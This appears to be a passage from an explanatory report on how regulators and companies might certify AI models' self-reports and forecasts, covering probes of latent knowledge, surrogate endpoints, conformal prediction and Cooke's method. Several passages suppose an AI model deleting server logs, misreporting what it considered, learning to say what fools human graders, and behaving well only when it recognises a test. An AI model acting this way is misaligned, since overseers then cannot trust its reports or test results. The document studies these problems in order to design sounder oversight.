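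The average similarity was 0.34 for accurate adapters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones, and the 95% interval for the difference was 0.16 to 0.36. The scores overlapped, with standard deviations of 0.26 and 0.10. If both groups followed bell curves, a randomly chosen accurate adapter would outscore an inaccurate one about 82% of the time. A pass mark of 0.28 would pass 59% of accurate adapters and 2% of inaccurate ones. If a report were as likely to be accurate as not before the test, a pass would raise the odds that it is accurate to about 26 to 1, while a fail would still leave a 30% chance that it is accurate.

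The company could not use those odds for its own model. All the accurate adapters were on the later version of the model and all the inaccurate ones were on the earlier version, so any other effect of the longer training could have contributed to the difference. The difference held across the 32 characters tested, but there was only one model of each kind.

Atkinson and colleagues also applied the measure to the 100 original characters within the earlier version, which reported more accurately for some characters than for others. This test is closer to the company's problem of deciding which of one model's statements to believe. The correlation between similarity and accuracy was only 0.197 (95% interval 0.006 to 0.375), so similarity accounted for about 4% of the variation in accuracy.

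The evidence for a common cause is stronger than the evidence for the test. When the researchers switched on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task, inaccurate adapters needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as accurate ones to recover the same share of their effect on the other task. In a 14-billion-parameter model, training only roughly the first quarter to half of the layers made the self-reports much more accurate. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the parts of a network that put things into words can use a preference only if it is stored in an early enough layer.

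Applying the test to deleted logs would raise further difficulties:

- The test needs examples of the behaviour as well as the report, so the company would still have to stage situations in which its model decides whether to delete logs. For the claim that the model considered deletion and rejected it, there is no obvious behaviour to examine.
- The researchers knew that each new preference was in a small adapter, whereas a deployed model's inclinations may be spread across all its weights.
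- A report can share a cause with behaviour and still be wrong, for example by getting the direction of a preference backwards. In smaller models, the stated weights tended to run opposite to the choices, and nobody knows why.
- Someone has to set the pass mark using reports whose accuracy is already known, then assume that it also works for reports nobody can check.

### Reading what a model takes to be true

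Researchers have also tried to bypass the report and read a model's beliefs from its activations. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, called this problem eliciting latent knowledge. Its example was a system that guards a diamond and knows that a thief has tampered with the camera. Developers could train the system to answer questions by rewarding answers that people judge correct. But the system could earn the same rewards by learning to say what a person watching the camera would believe. Those answers differ from what the system knows only when people are fooled, and in those cases people reward the wrong answer. Training a model to confess has the same weakness when the grader misses a deletion.

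In 2022 Collin Burns and co-authors tried to avoid human judgments altogether by looking for coherence inside the network. Their probe reads a model's activations for a statement and for its negation, and gives them probabilities p and q. Training adjusts the probe to minimise

(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)².

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 100%, and the second prevents the probe from answering 50% to everything. On a range of question sets, the probe was somewhat more accurate on average than the models' own answers.

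But a probe that called every true statement false and every false one true would score equally well on this formula, just as the forecasters who answered 90% and 10% to everything were equally coherent. Someone has to use a few known facts to determine which of the probe's two answers means "true". In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind showed that the formula also fits many properties other than truth. For instance, if a prompt mentions a character's opinion, the probe may learn to detect whether the character would agree with a statement.

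Recent results from Singh and colleagues suggest that a certifier should also require a probe that seems to read belief to beat a classifier given only the input. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had measured how strongly a network held a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when a text claimed that the capital was Rome. Each model then had to predict which of three levels its own result fell into. Llama-3-70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma-3-27B 48%. Classifiers given only the names, such as "France" and "Rome", reached 50% and 57%, possibly because they picked up how common the names are. A probe might do the same. Geiping objects more generally that a probe is itself an interpretation of the activations, fitted to data.

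Even a perfect probe would not show whether the ministry's forecast is right. Suppose the probe confirms that the model puts the chance of major dislocations by 2040 at 3%, as it reported. If the true chance is 10%, the model has stated its belief correctly, but the belief is off by 7 percentage points. A probe can recover a fact that the network has already taken in, such as the contents of a log it has read, but the network contains no record of what will happen in 2040. The ministry would need settled questions to check whether beliefs read in this way are calibrated, as it does for stated forecasts.

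A probe could still reveal that a model reports 3% when its internal estimate is 10%. But if the estimate changes with the wording of the question, as it did in the coherence tests, the model may have no single internal estimate for a probe to detect.

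## How should evidence from before and after the outcome be combined?

The ministry may by now have coherence scores, a record of revisions, grades for the model's reasoning and some settled questions. To combine them, it needs to know how strongly each proxy is related to accuracy. It can measure this relation on questions with known outcomes, but it has to argue that the relation also holds for questions about 2040, where no one can measure it yet. Medical researchers have long had the same problem, because drug trials that wait for patients to recover or die can take years.

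### Surrogate endpoints

To save time, researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure or tumour size, instead of the outcome that matters to the patient. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) describes a notorious failure of this approach. People with irregular beats from the heart's lower chambers have almost four times the risk of dying from cardiac complications. Three new drugs suppressed these beats, and more than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them, although no trial had tested whether they prevented deaths.

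The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo in people who had had a heart attack. In the drug group 63 people died, compared with 26 in the placebo group. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* gives the group sizes as 755 and 743, so the death rates were 8.3% and 3.5%.

Irregular heartbeats did predict death, but that correlation came from comparing patients with and without them. It didn't show what would happen to patients after a drug suppressed their irregular beats. The rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy in *Dutch Books for Language Models* has the same limitation. It comes from comparing models as their developers built them, so it doesn't show how accurate a model will be after training that rewards coherence.

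In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a valid surrogate. Let T be the true outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment. Besides predicting T, the surrogate must satisfy

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S),

which means that once S is known, the treatment provides no further information about T. For coherence, this would mean that among models with the same arbitrage profit, those trained to be coherent are as accurate as the others.

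*A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) shows that even a perfect correlation within each treatment group does not make a measure a valid surrogate for the outcome. To apply its argument to forecasts, suppose that a model's avoidable error is exactly twice its arbitrage profit after ordinary training, and exactly six times its arbitrage profit after training on coherence. Ordinary models with an average profit of 0.02 would have an average error of 0.04. If training on coherence halved the average profit to 0.01, the average error would rise to 0.06. Within each group, the more coherent model would always be the more accurate one, yet training on coherence would have made the models less accurate overall.

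Something similar happened in a trial of finasteride to prevent prostate cancer. Men who took the drug were less likely to develop cancer, but a larger share of their cancers were of the dangerous, high-grade kind. Training on coherence could likewise remove harmless contradictions, such as those caused by wording, and leave the ones that come from mistaken beliefs.

A surrogate that works for one treatment may fail for another. Statins lower cholesterol and prevent heart attacks. Hormone replacement therapy with oestrogen and progestin also lowers cholesterol, but a randomised trial found that it increased cardiac events. In language models, too, coherence and accuracy don't always improve together. Chandak and colleagues' training improved both, while ArbitrageForecaster did not reliably improve accuracy. A certifier would need many such comparisons to learn how well a change in coherence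 predicts a change in accuracy. Even in medicine, according to *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make*, researchers seldom have enough trials for this, and their estimates can be very imprecise.

Passing Prentice's test doesn't prove that a surrogate is valid, because the surrogate and the outcome may share a cause that the analysis omits, as *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out. In language models, general ability could be such a cause.

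The ministry can test how far a proxy's relation with accuracy extends by leaving whole subjects and horizons out of the estimate and checking the relation on them. For example, it could estimate the relation on questions that settle within a month, then test it on questions that take a year. If the relation weakens as the horizon lengthens, the ministry has little reason to rely on it over fourteen years. If the relation stays the same, the ministry has more reason to rely on it, but would still be assuming that it extends from one year to fourteen.

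### Turning a pass into a probability

Suppose half of all forecasters are reliable, and a check passes 95% of the reliable ones and 40% of the unreliable ones. Out of 1,000 forecasters, 475 reliable and 200 unreliable ones will pass. A pass therefore raises the ministry's confidence that a forecaster is reliable from 50% to 475/675, or about 70%. A failure lowers it to about 8%.

Now suppose developers train their models against the check until 90% of the unreliable ones pass. Of the 925 forecasters that pass, 475 are reliable, so the ministry can be only about 51% confident that a forecaster that passes is reliable. The check and the model's score may look the same as before, so the ministry has to find out whether the developer trained the model against the check.

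A second check helps most if it is independent of the first, meaning that passing one doesn't make passing the other more likely among either reliable or unreliable forecasters. Each pass then multiplies the odds that a forecaster is reliable by 0.95/0.40, or 2.375, and two passes raise confidence to 85%. But a forecaster who always answers 50% passes seven of the ten coherence checks described earlier, so passing those seven is much weaker evidence than passing seven independent checks. Suppose that, of the forecasters that pass the first check, 97% of the reliable ones and 70% of the unreliable ones also pass the second. The second pass then multiplies the odds by only 0.97/0.70, or about 1.4, and confidence reaches 77%.

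Outcomes enter the calculation in the same way. Suppose that events happen 3% of the time when reliable forecasters call them 3% likely, and 10% of the time when unreliable forecasters do. If a forecaster calls 50 independent events 3% likely and exactly one happens, that record is about 12 times as likely for a reliable forecaster as for an unreliable one.

| Evidence | Confidence that the forecaster is reliable |
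|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| One pass, after training against the check | 51% |
| One pass | 70% |
| Two passes on overlapping checks | 77% |
| Two passes on independent checks | 85% |
| 50 outcomes, no check | 92% |
| 50 outcomes and one pass | 97% |

The 50 outcomes provide almost as much evidence as three independent passes of the check. But if the ministry used these 50 questions to work out the check's pass rates, it needs different questions for the forecaster's record, to avoid counting the same outcomes twice.

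The pass rates are also estimates. If the 40% came from 20 unreliable forecasters, of whom eight passed, the true rate could easily be between 20% and 60%. Confidence after one pass would then be between 61% and 83%.

For the 2040 question, these uncertainties matter less than the assumption about the horizon. Suppose the ministry thinks there is an even chance that a forecaster who is reliable at ninety days is also reliable over fourteen years, and it treats the remaining forecasters as unreliable. Its confidence of 97% falls to 48%, and it should read the model's 3% as

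0.48 × 3% + 0.52 × 10% = 6.6%.

Without the pass, the figure would be 6.8%. If the ministry instead put the chance that reliability carries over at 80%, the figure would be 4.6%. The ministry would therefore gain more from studying how accuracy changes with the horizon than from adding another check.

### Conformal prediction

Those calculations depend on assumed rates for reliable and unreliable forecasters. Conformal prediction avoids this by using a model's past errors to set a range for the next outcome. The simplest version works as follows:

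1. Choose an acceptable failure rate α, such as 20%.
2. Collect n past forecasts with known outcomes that played no part in training the model, and calculate the size of each error.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Add this error to the new forecast and subtract it from the forecast to get the two ends of the range.

Suppose a model has made nine forecasts of the unemployment rate, with errors of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.2 percentage points. With α at 20%, the error to use is the eighth smallest (10 × 0.8 = 8), which is 0.7. If the next forecast is 5.0%, the range is 4.3% to 5.7%.

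If the new case is like the old ones, its outcome has at least an 80% chance of falling in a range made this way. The model's error on the new case is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking, and the outcome falls outside the range only if the error takes one of the last two. This holds even for a poor model, but its range will be wide.

The guarantee applies to a range of outcomes, not to a probability. For a yes-or-no question, that range is a set of acceptable answers. If 3% of such events happen, a set containing just "no" is right 97% of the time, whether the model's forecasts were 1% or 20%. The ministry could therefore get a valid 95% guarantee and still not know whether 3% was a good forecast.

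The method also needs the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that if they are not, the chance that the range contains the outcome falls by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. If the distribution shifted by 0.02 a year, the distance after fourteen years could be as large as 0.28, and a 90% guarantee would fall to 62%. But the ministry can't measure this distance, because it has no outcomes from the new distribution.

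Giving recent cases more weight can correct for some kinds of change. It keeps the loss small when conditions drift slowly, according to *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022). After an abrupt change, the loss is small only once there are many cases from after the change. If AI suddenly changed how employers hire, the ministry would have to wait for those cases.

*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to past questions that resemble the new ones. This requires examples of the new questions but not their answers. The ministry could easily write questions about 2040 and use them to correct for differences in subject and wording, but this wouldn't correct for a change in how often the answer to similar questions is yes.

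### Cooke's method

Cooke's method also relies on questions with known answers, but it uses them to decide which experts to trust. Roger Cooke developed it in the late 1980s, and others have since applied it to nuclear safety, volcanoes and melting ice sheets. Each expert answers the questions of interest along with seed questions, whose answers the expert doesn't know but the analyst does or soon will. For each quantity, the expert gives three numbers that the true value has, in their view, a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

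If the expert is calibrated, about 5% of the true values will fall below the first figure, 45% between the first and second, 45% between the second and third, and 5% above the third. For N seed questions with observed shares sₖ and expected shares pₖ, the method calculates

T = 2N Σ sₖ log(sₖ/pₖ).

The expert's accuracy score is the probability that a calibrated expert would get a T at least this large. With 20 seed questions, an expert whose counts in the four groups are 1, 9, 9 and 1 matches the expected shares exactly and scores 1. An expert with counts of 4, 6, 6 and 4 gave ranges that were too narrow and scores about 0.006.

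An expert's weight is this accuracy score multiplied by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, so experts can't get a high weight just by giving very wide ranges. Experts whose accuracy score is below a cut-off get no weight. If the two experts' ranges were equally narrow and both passed the cut-off, the first would get about 170 times the second's weight.

Such large differences make sense only if experts' performance varies a lot. Colson and Cooke (2018) report in *Expert elicitation* that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, examined 49 studies with 530 experts. They calculated weights from about 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. The weighted combination had a better overall score than an equally weighted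 one in 42 of the 49 studies. Its average accuracy score was lower (0.43 compared with 0.54), but its narrower ranges more than made up for this.

The results come partly from the method's inventor, but they are hard to attribute to luck. When the researchers shuffled the answers among the experts in each panel, they could not reproduce the original differences in performance.

All these tests used seed questions, because researchers rarely get to observe the quantities that a study is really about (Colson and Cooke, 2017, *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*). The tests therefore show that experts who do well on some seed questions tend to do well on others from the same study. The ministry would need to assume that experts who do well on questions settling next year also tend to do well on questions about 2040.

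It would also need many seed questions with little in common. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) estimates that 18–21 seed questions in three social-science studies carried as much information as 11–13 independent ones. In simulations with related questions, a test that should have rejected 5% of calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them. In Calleo's model, if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, they can't carry more information than about 15 independent questions, however many are asked. Questions about next year's labour market could easily be this closely related, since one recession would affect most of them.

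*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) tests a simplified version on language models, with weights based on a logarithmic score. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, the weights raised the accuracy of a mixed panel of seven models from 83.8% to 87.8%, but the best model alone scored 88.0%. With three strong models, the gain over equal weights was about 2 points on MMLU-Pro and 0.2 on MMLU. The weights are therefore most useful for keeping weak models from lowering the panel's accuracy. These were exam questions, so the gains may not carry over to forecasts.

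### Tests, real use and later changes

Conformal prediction and Cooke's method both assume that a forecaster treats questions with known answers the same way as other questions. This assumption may not hold for AI models, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently.

Suppose the company runs 3,000 staged sessions and finds no deleted logs. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the deletion rate is 0.1%. But if the model recognised 90% of the sessions as tests and would never delete logs in a test, only the other 300 sessions provide evidence about its behaviour on the real server, and the bound is 1%. If it recognised all of them, the sessions provide no bound. The company doesn't know how many sessions the model recognised, and can't find out by running more of the same kind.

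The company can make its tests more realistic, but it should also check a random sample of real sessions, using log copies that the model can't access. If deletions are more common in that sample than in the tests, the company can't safely rely on the test results.

Real use also varies more than tests do. For the prediction exercise that Chan proposes, a regulator could write tests with a wider range of inputs than the developer used. If the developer predicts their results little better than chance, it probably doesn't understand how far its own test results generalise.

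A certificate can fail even if nobody retrains the model, for example after an operator changes the model's configuration to cut costs. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) covers 8 models under 12 configurations that differed in quantization (storing a model's numbers less precisely to save memory) and temperature (how random its answers are). Testing a model under the configuration used for calibration could substantially overstate how often its conformal sets would contain the right answer once the configuration changed.

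Other models can have a similar effect. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), prediction sets that should have contained the right answer 90% of the time did so only 74% of the time when a model saw other models unanimously give a wrong answer, even though the questions had not changed. A certificate for a model working alone therefore shouldn't cover the same model working in a group.

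### What a certificate should contain

A defensible certificate would give enough detail for others to decide whether it covers a particular claim. The table shows examples, with invented results, of what the company and the ministry might write.

| Entry | Company: deletion of logs | Ministry: labour-market forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| System | Model version, instructions, tools, quantization and temperature | The same, plus the search engine and any averaging of answers |
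| Domain | Routine maintenance on one type of server | Yes-or-no questions about national employment statistics |
| Horizon | Sessions in the next three months | Questions that settle within a year |
| Evidence | 3,000 staged sessions with no deletions | 200 settled questions with forecasts of 3%, of which six came true |
| Error bound | Deletions in at most 0.1% of sessions, with 95% confidence | At most about 6% of such events happen, with 95% confidence |
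| Assumptions | Sessions are independent, reviewers catch every deletion, and the model behaves the same way in real sessions | Outcomes are independent, and new questions resemble the old ones |
| Expiry | Three months, any change to the system, or four deletions in 1,000 checked real sessions | One year, any change to the system, or an abrupt change in the labour market |

The company's limit of four deletions comes from its error bound. If the true rate were 0.1%, the probability of four or more deletions in 1,000 sessions would be about 2%. A single deletion would not contradict the certificate, though the company may still want to stop using the model after the first one.

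The ministry's certificate doesn't cover the 3% forecast for 2040, because 2040 is beyond the certificate's horizon. The ministry could attach the model's coherence scores and reasoning to the forecast, but it would have to leave the error bound blank. It could also publish its own adjusted figure, such as the 6.6% calculated above, with the assumptions behind it.

People should apply bad results, as well as good ones, only within the domain tested. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors extended the arrhythmia trial's warning to kinds of heart disease the trial had not studied. Likewise, a model that fails on employment questions may still be reliable on other topics.

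Auditing proposals from 2026 cover some of these entries. The Manifund page about timestamping pass marks lists several that would have testers record their criteria before seeing results, including a January draft from NIST, the US standards agency, and a 48-author paper on auditing advanced AI. Recording criteria in advance makes the evidence more credible, but it doesn't supply an error bound or an expiry date. Few testers seem to do it. According to the same page, the Evaluation Cards documentation format has a field for plans registered in advance, and a survey of 635 benchmarks found it filled in for 0.0% of them. However, one assurance firm told the page's author that its assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing, so the practice may be more common than published documents suggest.

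System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, could provide the entries on the system and the evidence, since they describe a particular model and its test results. The developer alone can't fill in the other entries, the domain and the assumptions, because they depend on how each buyer uses the model. The ministry and the company could start from the same system card but would need different certificates.
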